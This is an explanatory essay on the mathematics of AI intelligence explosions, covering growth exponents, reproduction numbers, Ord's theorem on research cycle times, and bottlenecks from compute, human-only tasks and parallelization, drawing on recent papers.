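The 1 in this formula is the exponent for exponential growth. The larger workforce adds λ to it, and rising difficulty subtracts β, so growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. With the illustrative values above, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, p is 0.5 when people do the research and 1.3 when AI does it. If β were 0.9, p would be 0.9 even with full automation, and growth would still be slower than exponential. More computing power speeds up growth through the factor C^λ but does not change p, as long as the stock of computing power does not grow in response to A.

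The result depends heavily on the step from A to L. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that this step treats thinking as the only source of progress. Researchers also need experiments, and if those keep using as much computing power as before, the simple model overstates the case for a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the model also errs in the other direction, because counting only efficiency describes a growing number of equally capable researchers and leaves out what laboratories gain by making each one more intelligent.

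The value of p also depends on the share of research labor that AI supplies. If people and AI systems can replace one another freely, so that their labor adds up, a 1 percent rise in A raises total labor by 1 percent times AI's share, and p at that moment is 1 − β + λ × (AI's share). With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, p passes 1 when AI supplies 62.5 percent of the labor. In this case p rises as A rises instead of staying constant.

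Growth can also accelerate when several technologies improve one another, even if none would accelerate alone. Suppose the pace of software improvement is proportional to (software)^0.5 × (hardware)^0.6, and the pace of hardware improvement is proportional to (hardware)^0.5 × (software)^0.6. If either stood still, the other's percentage growth rate would fall as it improved. If both start equal and improve together, the pace of each is proportional to its own level raised to the power 1.1, so its percentage growth rate rises. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the general condition for a network of research fields that raise one another's productivity, including a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research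 and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

### Two meanings of "multiplication factor"

Writers on AI often say that a process takes off when some number passes 1. In a reactor that number is k, the ratio of the size of one generation to the size of the one before, and a constant k above 1 gives only exponential growth. In much of the recent work on AI, the number is a marginal measure of how a small increase in A changes the pace of further increases. If that measure is constant and above 1, growth is faster than exponential.

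Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use elasticity, a marginal measure from economics. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. Their total elasticity is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1 percent, counting every path by which A affects its own progress. One path is direct, since existing techniques can make new ones easier or harder to find. The other runs through AI capabilities, since better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The elasticity of this second path is the product of the elasticities of its two steps. If the direct elasticity is 0.5 and the two steps have elasticities of 1 and 0.8, the total is 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3.

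For dA/dt = cA^p, a 1 percent rise in A raises dA/dt by p percent, so the total elasticity is p. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with A when outside inputs are held fixed. This happens when the total elasticity is above 1.

The table shows this measure next to k. In the three cases where A grows, each period counts as one generation, and k is the gain in A during one period divided by the gain in the previous period.

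| Process | k | Total elasticity | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi's pile | 1.0006 throughout | 1 | exponential |
| A doubles every year | 2 throughout | 1 | exponential |
| p = 1.2, first doubling in one year | 2.5, 2.9, 3.7, 5.4 and rising | 1.2 | hyperbolic |
| A goes 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 | 1.67, 1.40, 1.29 and falling | 0.5 | slower than exponential |

Fermi's pile was supercritical, but its total elasticity was exactly 1. In the bottom row, every generation of improvement is larger than the last, so the process is supercritical in the nuclear sense even though its growth rate is falling. Output raises k only in the p = 1.2 curve. A constant marginal measure above 1 therefore corresponds to a steadily rising k.

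A percentage lead can hold steady, grow or shrink, depending on the case. Suppose one laboratory begins 10 percent ahead of another and both follow the same equation. If growth is exponential, the leader stays 10 percent ahead. If p is 2 and the trailing laboratory takes 12 months to double, the lead grows to 22 percent at month 12 and 57 percent at month 18. In the bottom row of the table, the lead shrinks to 5 percent after one period and to 2 percent after four.

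Burtsev builds his reproduction number around what happens to a small lead of this kind. He measures capability by x, the natural logarithm of how many times cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. If the tasks cost a tenth of what they used to, x is 2.3. The logarithm matters because a gap between two values of x is a percentage lead in A. His equation is

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ,

where r is the baseline productivity of research, f(x) falls as research gets harder, and e^Φ is the boost from AI. In the full model, Φ depends on the value of x some time earlier, because an improvement takes time to feed back into research.

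The reproduction number is g/s. The recursive gain, g, is the increase in Φ for each unit of x. It counts only the part of AI's potential help that gets through evaluation, training and deployment to the next system. Burtsev calls this fraction operational closure, and it can be high even when people do much of the work, provided they efficiently check and absorb what the AI produces. The hardening of research, s, is the proportional rate at which f falls for each unit of x.

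Now remove the delay and hold g and s constant. Then f(x) is proportional to e^(−sx) and the boost to e^(gx), so with the constants absorbed into r,

dx/dt = r × e^((g−s)x).

Since x is the logarithm of A, A is e^x and dA/dt is A times dx/dt. Therefore

dA/dt = r × A × A^(g−s) = rA^(1+g−s), and so p = 1 + g − s.

This is the same result as for Jones's equation, with g in place of λ and s in place of β. The baseline productivity r appears only as a constant factor. Doubling it, for example by hiring staff or buying chips, makes everything happen twice as fast and halves the time to any singularity, but it does not change p or g/s. A laboratory can therefore progress very quickly with a reproduction number below 1, or slowly with one above 1.

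The reproduction number and the total elasticity pass 1 at the same point, where g equals s, but elsewhere they differ. The relation is

p − 1 = s × (g/s − 1).

The reproduction number shows which side of the boundary a process is on, but not how sharply it accelerates. It is 1.6 both when g is 0.8 and s is 0.5, and when g is 0.16 and s is 0.1, but p is 1.3 in the first case and only 1.06 in the second. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the first process diverges after 64 months, while the second takes more than 24 years.

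Other measures in this literature are the same kind of ratio. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into a product of three terms that is easier to estimate. This product equals λ/β when the AI workforce is proportional to A. Forethought uses the "returns to software R&D," the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. In the toy model that accelerates, this is 1.71, while the total elasticity, p, is 1.42. If 1.71 were mistaken for p, each doubling would be expected to take 61 percent as long as the one before, when it takes 75 percent.

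All of these numbers describe a process at one moment, and they can change as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system whose computing cost is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI is good at improving. Progress on that part can speed up dramatically, and growth in overall efficiency may speed up with it for a while. But as that part's cost approaches zero, further improvements to it hardly affect the total. If the two parts cost the same at the start, improving that one can at most double overall efficiency, however large the total elasticity was when the spurt began.

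## Why the time per cycle decides whether growth diverges

The equations in which growth becomes infinite assume that an improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to test an idea, train a model that uses it and deploy that model before the model can help find the next idea. Toby Ord of Oxford University argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this delay determines whether growth can become infinite.

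His everyday example is a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker, which then plays it back louder. If the two are 30 meters apart, each round takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume climbs in steps. Steps that short are hard to hear, and a smooth curve describes them well enough. A round of AI research, by contrast, can take months or years.

### Finitely many cycles

Let A(n) be the level after n cycles, and let f(A) be the gain from a cycle that starts at A. Then

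A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)).

A can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many cycles finish before then or a single cycle adds an infinite amount. If every cycle takes six months, only 20 finish in a decade, and each adds a finite amount to a finite level. So A is still finite at the end of that decade and every later one, however steeply f rises.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the smooth version, dA/dt = A² with time measured in cycles, reaches infinity after one cycle's time. When growth comes in separate cycles, each adding A² to A, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The gains grow by factors of 4, 9, 49 and 1,849, so the multiplication factor, k, rises steeply, but A is still finite after every cycle. If each cycle takes six months, A passes 3 million after two and a half years.

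The doubling time is misleading here because it shrinks toward zero while the generation time stays at six months. A doubles almost 11 times during the last of those cycles, or once every 17 days on average, and about 22 times during the next one. Ord concludes that a doubling time shrinking toward zero is a sign of super-exponential growth, but that a singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks toward zero.

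### What a singularity requires

Now let the cycles differ in length, and let T(n) be the time the nth one takes. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times, T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + …, add up to a finite total;
- the gains in A add up to infinity.

If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles fit in before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never passes a certain level. But if the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish within that total time, and A passes every level.

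Even if each cycle is shorter than the last, the cycles may not shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n years, so that the first takes a year, the second six months and the third four months. The total time grows slowly but without limit, and passes ten years after about 12,400 cycles. If the nth cycle takes 1/n² years instead, all of them together take 1.64 years. Ord recounts that Hans Moravec found the same boundary in his models of machines that design faster machines. There is a singularity if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, each cycle takes half as long as the last, which is more than fast enough.

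Ord illustrates the theorem with two loops, in which a tiny difference in how fast the cycles shorten matters more than a vast difference in how much each cycle increases A. In the first loop, the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. This loop never diverges, because its cycle times add up to infinity. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This loop does diverge, because its cycle times add up to a finite total while its gains, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, add up to infinity.

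Whether a process diverges is a poor guide to how fast it grows over any period that people would live through. For example, if both loops start at A = 1 and the first cycle takes a month, the loop that never diverges goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in a little over two months. The other loop diverges after about 100.6 months. By month 50 it has added about 69 to A over some 4 × 10^29 cycles, and each new cycle is shorter than the time light takes to cross a proton. For practically its whole run, it is far behind the loop that never diverges.

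### Growth between exponential and divergent

The equation dA/dt = cA × ln A gives growth that is faster than exponential but never diverges. To see its shape, let u be ln A. Then du/dt is dA/dt divided by A, which is cu, so u grows exponentially and

A(t) = A0^(e^(ct)).

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, and so preferred this equation to those with p above 1.

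Growth of this kind is rare among smooth equations, but it is typical when cycles have a fixed length. If each cycle adds cA^p and p is above 1, then once A is large, each cycle multiplies ln A by roughly p. This again gives a double exponential, whereas the same power law gave a hyperbola when feedback was instant. Ord therefore regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the default for AI that improves AI.

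In a milder case, A grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on. A then follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never diverges. A reactor follows the same curve when its operator withdraws a control rod at a steady speed. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a stronger condition than self-sustaining acceleration. If the cycle time is fixed, growth can sustain its own acceleration but can't meet that stronger condition.

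Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, took up Ord's point two months later and proved a version of it for Jones's equation. They suppose that an improvement reaches the AI workforce only after a delay D, while research gets harder at once:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t−D)^λ.

Writing B for A^β turns this into

dB/dt = βc × B(t−D)^(λ/β),

so the pace of B at any moment depends only on its value a time D earlier. During the first stretch of length D, that earlier value belongs to the known, finite past, so B is finite when the stretch ends. The same reasoning then applies to the next stretch, and to every one after it. If λ/β is above 1, growth is eventually doubly exponential, with ln A multiplying by λ/β in each period of length D. For a delay of three months and a ratio of 1.386, ln A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

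### Delays in a reactor and delays in a laboratory

A chain reaction in a reactor of fixed shape and materials has a fixed generation time as well as a fixed k. The earlier model, in which a reactor's own heat raises k, kept the generation time constant and still reached infinity, in apparent contradiction of Ord's theorem. It did so because the equation treats neutrons as a smooth flow and puts no limit on k. With a generation time of a ten-thousandth of a second, the 1.3 seconds before that singularity contain about 13,000 generations. In uranium-235, k cannot exceed 2.4, so the neutron population could grow by at most that factor in each generation, which is very fast but still only exponential growth.

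AI research has no obvious counterpart to the limit of 2.4, and its generation time can change.

Delayed neutrons show why the second point matters. They kept the Chicago pile slow enough to control, and no operator can shorten the half-lives that set their timing. The delay stops limiting how fast the reaction grows only when a reactor goes prompt critical, meaning that prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction.

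Something similar could happen in AI research, because it contains loops of very different lengths. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. If the quick loops cannot sustain growth by themselves, the slow ones limit its pace, as delayed neutrons did in the pile.

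Ord thinks this is the case. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might make some gains, but he expects them to run out soon unless the model inside it also changes. The proof by Li and colleagues does not cover a system with an additional channel through which improvements feed back immediately, so it does not settle the question. If the total elasticity of that channel alone stayed above 1, the equation would diverge however long the other delays were, which would be the counterpart of prompt criticality.

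A laboratory can also shorten the slow steps, which no reactor operator can do. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this for training. At the time, training a leading model took about three months, and a company's major releases came one to two years apart. Laboratories normally use better algorithms to make the next model more capable, but they could instead use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time.

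Doing so slows progress surprisingly little. Forethought roughly estimates that, if retraining took no time, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, halving the whole cycle also means halving the training run, which uses up one more doubling, so the pace doubles after six doublings instead of five. If each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, and the first takes the same time in both cases, the singularity comes about 20 percent later. The slowdown is much larger in a more extreme case, where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software efficiency, because retraining then makes it take two.

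Retraining also causes a longer delay if full automation arrives suddenly, before laboratories have had a reason to shorten their training runs. In Forethought's toy model, AI takes over all the research when a training run still lasts 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. With middling assumptions about how quickly research gets harder, the model reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the initial run lasts 30 days instead, the time with retraining falls to 10 months.

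Forethought presents these results as a rough research note. They assume that laboratories can do enough of the training in parallel, and that training can keep getting faster without limit. The second assumption allows the model to reach infinity, but Ord expects training time to fall for a while and then reach a minimum.

A better model also doesn't automatically shorten the cycle. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI agents, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can keep producing better agents while its method of improving them stays the same. A person or an AI system has to improve the method too. The delay also depends on how developers organize their work. In his illustrative scenarios, Burtsev assigns a delay of 0.3 years to a closed laboratory with fast internal cycles and one year to competing blocs that have to replicate each other's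 advances.

So automation may remove the steps that keep AI research slow. In some of those steps, people read the results and decide what to do next. This is another difference from delayed neutrons, which only give an operator time to act. A person reviewing an experiment takes time too, but might also notice that something is wrong.

### What more research effort can do

If the delay stays fixed, adding researchers and chips speeds up the feedback only to a point. Burtsev derives the limit by following a small gain in x, the logarithm of capability, such as a slight lead over where a laboratory would otherwise have been. Let μ be the rate at which this lead grows, v the current pace of progress in x, and T the delay. As before, g is the recursive gain, s is the rate at which research gets harder, and the reproduction number R is g/s. The lead then satisfies

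μ + vs = vg × e^(−μT).

The term vs is the rate at which rising difficulty wears the lead away. The right-hand side is what the lead contributes through better AI. It includes e^(−μT) because the feedback reflects the lead as it was a time T ago, when it was smaller. Dividing by vs gives

1 + μ/(vs) = R × e^(−μT).

If R is above 1, μ is positive and the left-hand side is more than 1. So e^(μT) must be less than R, and therefore

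μ < ln(R)/T.

More effort raises v and brings μ closer to this limit, but μ can never exceed it. At best, the lead multiplies by R once per delay, so the limit has the same form as the growth rate of a neutron population, (ln k)/T.

Suppose R is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the value Burtsev uses in his main scenarios. If vs is 1 per year, the lead grows at a rate of 29 percent a year. A tenfold increase in the pace of research raises that to 68 percent, and further increases cannot take it past 81 percent. Cutting the delay to one month raises the limit sixfold, to 487 percent. A laboratory that already has plenty of chips and researchers therefore gains more from a shorter cycle than from more of either.

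This limit applies to a small lead while R and T stay roughly constant. If R rises as AI improves, the limit rises with it. Burtsev adds that other obstacles, such as the difficulty of dividing research among more and more workers, may slow progress before the delay does.

### Growth with a floor on the cycle

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Every useful loop seems to include some step that takes a minimum amount of time. If he is right, no real process will diverge, and the question may seem to have no practical importance.

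But a floor on the time per cycle starts to slow growth only when the doubling time has shrunk to about the length of a cycle. Until then, growth in steps stays close to the smooth curve. How low the floor is therefore matters more than whether there is one. On the hyperbolic curve with p = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, for example, the sixth doubling takes six months, so a fixed six-month cycle begins to slow growth after about a 30-fold rise in A. A one-day cycle would not do so until A had doubled about 43 times, a rise of several trillion-fold, and some other limit would very probably have stopped growth by then.

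The equation that Li and colleagues studied shows what happens when the delay matters from early on. Their illustrative values are a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and initial growth of 15.4 percent a month, which is a doubling time of 4.5 months. A λ above 1 means that researchers gain more from working alongside others than they lose through duplicated effort. The table shows how many months A takes to rise by various multiples, with and without a three-month delay, compared with exponential growth at the same initial rate.

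| Rise in A | No delay | Three-month delay | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.9 | 16 | 15 |
| 1,000-fold | 15.5 | 33 | 45 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 16.6 | 43 | 90 |
| infinite | 16.65 | never | never |

The delayed process at first lags the exponential, because for the first three months its AI workforce is no better than it was at the start. It still reaches a millionfold rise in about half the time the exponential takes. The delay removes the singularity and adds more than two years, but growth remains far faster than exponential.

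A half-year delay does not prevent a very abrupt transition in Burtsev's model either. In his fastest scenario, AI goes from broad competence at economically and scientifically relevant tasks to performance far beyond that in 0.45 years, which is shorter than a single delay. With no feedback from AI to research, the same step takes 72 years. He chose the values to show different kinds of behavior, so these figures are not forecasts.

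Ord sketches what he considers a plausible course for an explosion with a floor, assuming that each cycle multiplies A by about the same factor. He divides it into four phases, numbered from 0:

- **Phase 0:** people do the research, and A grows exponentially at the speed they set.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work, cycles shorten, and the growth rate climbs.
- **Phase 2:** cycles can shorten no further, and A grows exponentially again, now at machine speed.
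- **Phase 3:** A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Only phase 1 is super-exponential, and even there the growth rate rises more slowly toward the end.

Suppose each cycle raises A by 50 percent, the first takes six months, and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before. With no minimum cycle time, A diverges at month 60. If no cycle can take less than one month, the process reaches that minimum at month 50, after 17 cycles, when A is about 985 times its starting level. A then grows about 130-fold a year, compared with 2.25-fold a year at the original pace. By month 60, A is about 57,000 times its starting level, compared with 58 times if every cycle had taken six months.

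The ceiling in phase 3 may be far below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord suggests that growth might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or earlier because of shortcomings in the AI that began the process. If so, two explosions could end at quite different levels.

Growth could be dangerous even if its rate jumped once and never rose again. Ord imagines that human researchers would have advanced capability along some curve A(t), and that automation changes this to A(10t). The curve keeps its shape, so exponential growth stays exponential and there is no singularity, but each year now brings a decade's worth of progress. Safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's response would have only a tenth of the time unless they sped up too.

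## The argument that AI research raises its own multiplication factor

A single jump in the speed of research, like the tenfold one Ord imagines, leaves the shape of the growth curve alone. For growth to outrun an exponential, better AI has to keep making AI research more productive. The case that it will do so rests on five premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better AI systems make that research more productive.
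3. The gain in productivity outpaces the rise in research difficulty.
4. The improvements reach the AI systems that do the research.
5. All of this stays true over a wide range of capability.

In Jones's equation, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. The λ term appears only if AI does the research, gets better at it and benefits from its own discoveries. For these gains to outpace the rising difficulty of research, λ must be greater than β. If all these conditions hold, but not over a wide range, growth accelerates for a while and then slows.

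### Yudkowsky's argument from Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008, Yudkowsky summarized the argument by saying that progress in chips had been exponential so far, but "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once ever-better computers took over the research. He used the example of a bond, where the total interest received grows linearly if the owner spends the interest, but exponentially if the owner buys more bonds with it. People with unchanging brains had already produced roughly exponential progress in technology, so he expected progress to become faster than exponential once its output was used to improve the researchers themselves.

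Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI's progress would either accelerate sharply or level off, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He used real programs as examples of leveling off. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites code to run faster, can optimize its own code, but it speeds up only once, by perhaps 50 percent, and then never improves again. EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled.

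The slogan leaves out a step. Reinvesting the interest on a bond turns linear growth into exponential growth, with a fixed k. Reinvestment would likewise turn exponential growth into something faster if Moore's law had been exponential with a fixed amount of research, but it was not. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to sustain steady growth. With a fixed number of researchers, chips would have improved at a falling percentage rate, so p starts at 1 − β, which is below 1. Letting the computers do the research adds λ, which may or may not be enough to raise p above 1.

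The range of exponents that give fairly steady growth is also wider than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Suppose A first doubles in 12 months. After A has grown a thousandfold, the next doubling takes 8.5 months if p is 1.05 and 17 months if p is 0.95. People living through either case would probably call the growth exponential.

### Tasks that only people can do

AI systems already do some AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The gains also reach later models. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent, an example given by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute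 Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

A skeptic can reply that this is mostly coding, and that people still choose the problems and judge the results. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. But in some situations, AI systems can already predict better than experts which research ideas will work. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. So the premise that AI can do AI research is already partly true, and the dispute is about how much of the research AI can do.

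Some people object that none of this is new, since humanity has always used its tools to make better ones. Engineers, for example, use computer chips to design the next generation of chips. Cunningham and colleagues agree that most technologies probably feed back on themselves in some way. Yudkowsky answers that farming and science never rewired the brains that invented them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives an answer that is easier to quantify: as AI replaces people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research.

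When human and AI labor add up, AI raises p by λ times its share of the labor. If λ is 0.8, a tool that supplies 5 percent of the labor adds 0.04 to p, while AI that supplies all of it adds 0.8. Even if this feedback has existed since the first tools, AI could make it strong enough to matter for the first time. Kremer's population data also show that the population of tool-making humans has not always grown at a steady rate.

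The more serious objection is that the tasks still left to humans will slow down the rest of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this by assuming that AI can do some research tasks and not others, however many copies are running. Most earlier models simply add up researchers. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

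Let h be the share of tasks that only people can do, and L the number of human researchers. Even with unlimited AI labor on all other tasks, total research effort cannot exceed

L × h^(−1/(1−σ)).

Here σ measures how far extra output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If σ is 0, extra output can't make up for any of the shortage. In that case, if AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the people all move to the remaining tenth, and research effort is at most ten times what it was. With Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. In both cases, if h stays at a tenth, better AI eventually stops increasing research effort, and p falls back to 1 − β.

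But growth can keep accelerating without h reaching zero, as long as h keeps shrinking fast enough. With σ at 0.61, λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, h has to fall by about 16 percent each time A doubles, for instance from 10 percent of tasks to 8.4 percent. AI also has to need less computing power for the same work. If it only learns to do more tasks, the laboratory spreads the same chips over more work, and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

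Tadepalli estimates how fast h is shrinking from tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than some length and none longer. On that assumption, and given the spread of lengths among METR's tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more computing power. Even so, his central estimate is that h is shrinking more than three times as fast as acceleration requires.

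Task length may be a poor guide to what is hard to automate, though. A good researcher might take ten minutes to decide which experiment is worth a month of computing time. If AI remained bad at such decisions, h could stop shrinking while the measured task lengths kept growing.

### Rising research difficulty

In what Yudkowsky called the intelligence fizzle, returns to extra computing work are logarithmic. If research effort rises only with the logarithm of A, doubling A from 1,000 to 2,000 raises effort by 10 percent, and doubling it from 1 million to 2 million raises it by 5 percent. As A grows, the boost from better AI shrinks toward zero, and p falls toward 1 − β.

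Yudkowsky thought human evolution was evidence against this, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens as from Australopithecus to Homo erectus. He admitted in a footnote that this comparison was "incredibly oversimplified." The comparison is also about how hard it was for natural selection to find better brains, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a laboratory to find better algorithms.

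The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, does not measure how much additional research a better model produces. The index has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, which might seem to support the fizzle. But its scale is arbitrary, so ten more points could mean a little more research or a great deal more. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the exponential of the index, which turns the same data into a power law.

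A more direct approach compares past progress with past effort. Full automation produces acceleration only if the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency. Easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, are each available only once, even when AI does the research. The table gives Tadepalli's estimate and four he collected from earlier work.

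| Field | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| AI efficiency, mainly in running models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above it. If β is 0.5, returns of 1.89 give a p of about 1.45, while returns of 1.07 give a p of 1.035, and growth would look almost exponential for a long time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that with returns between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that returns stay at that level and that nothing else slows progress.

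Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range meant to span the published evidence. Growth accelerated without limit in 49 percent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are noisy and come from past AI development. In 80 percent of the simulations, slow efficiency gains limited growth more than tasks that only people can do. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other quantities together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

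Returns that are above 1 now could also fall later. *From AGI to ASI* calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing 2024 work by the philosopher David Thorstad. In finite natural systems, frictions usually slow growth long before any singularity, and the growth curve becomes S-shaped. The paper adds that nobody knows at what point those frictions would set in for AI research.

### Computing power for experiments

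Better AI might also fail to speed up research because testing ideas takes computing power. A laboratory with a million brilliant AI researchers but no spare chips could not find out which of their ideas work.

Whether this stops the feedback depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu work out three cases, shown here in the notation of Jones's equation. The last column uses λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and equal weights for labor and compute.

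| How labor and compute combine | Growth exponent p | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labor easily replaces compute | 1 − β + λ | 1.3 |
| Intermediate case | 1 − β + λ × (weight of labor) | 0.9 |
| Labor cannot make up for missing compute | 1 − β | 0.5 |

In the last case, growth is faster than exponential only if β is negative, meaning that research gets easier as it advances. Research would then have accelerated even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

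They tried to find out which case is right from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so companies should have shifted strongly toward compute if labor and compute can replace each other. In the basic version of the estimate, each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58 percent rise in compute per employee. Any figure above 1 puts AI research in the first row of the table.

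The second version accounts for the growing size of the best models. If only experiments close to that size are informative, each one costs more as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu counted how many a company could afford. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

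The data are too limited to show which version is right. They cover only 27 combinations of company and year, and the headcounts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute that year on final training runs and the other 90 percent on experiments. The two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time.

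More able researchers might also learn as much from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. This ability does not change p if it stays fixed. But if AI systems kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests, the supply of useful experiments would grow with A, and the feedback could continue on the same chips.

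Even then, the discoveries themselves may need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for pretraining have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A any further adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because laboratories were building larger ones, and with a fixed supply of chips they might have looked for different algorithms.

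AI could also increase the supply of chips. It could help design better chips and build more of them, and its revenue could pay for them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software improvements alone can sustain acceleration at about 50 percent. It gives about 65 percent for improvements in chip technology alone and 80 percent for growth in chip production alone. These are subjective estimates. The feedback through chips is much slower than through software, and it also depends on local politics. Opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

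Davidson and colleagues model feedback between fields of research together with feedback through the economy, and find that growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns. Their simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation would not prevent this singularity if automation advances fast enough, but a minimum time per research cycle would.

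### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation allows for some duplicated effort, through λ, but still implies that a laboratory could progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and holds that research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer.

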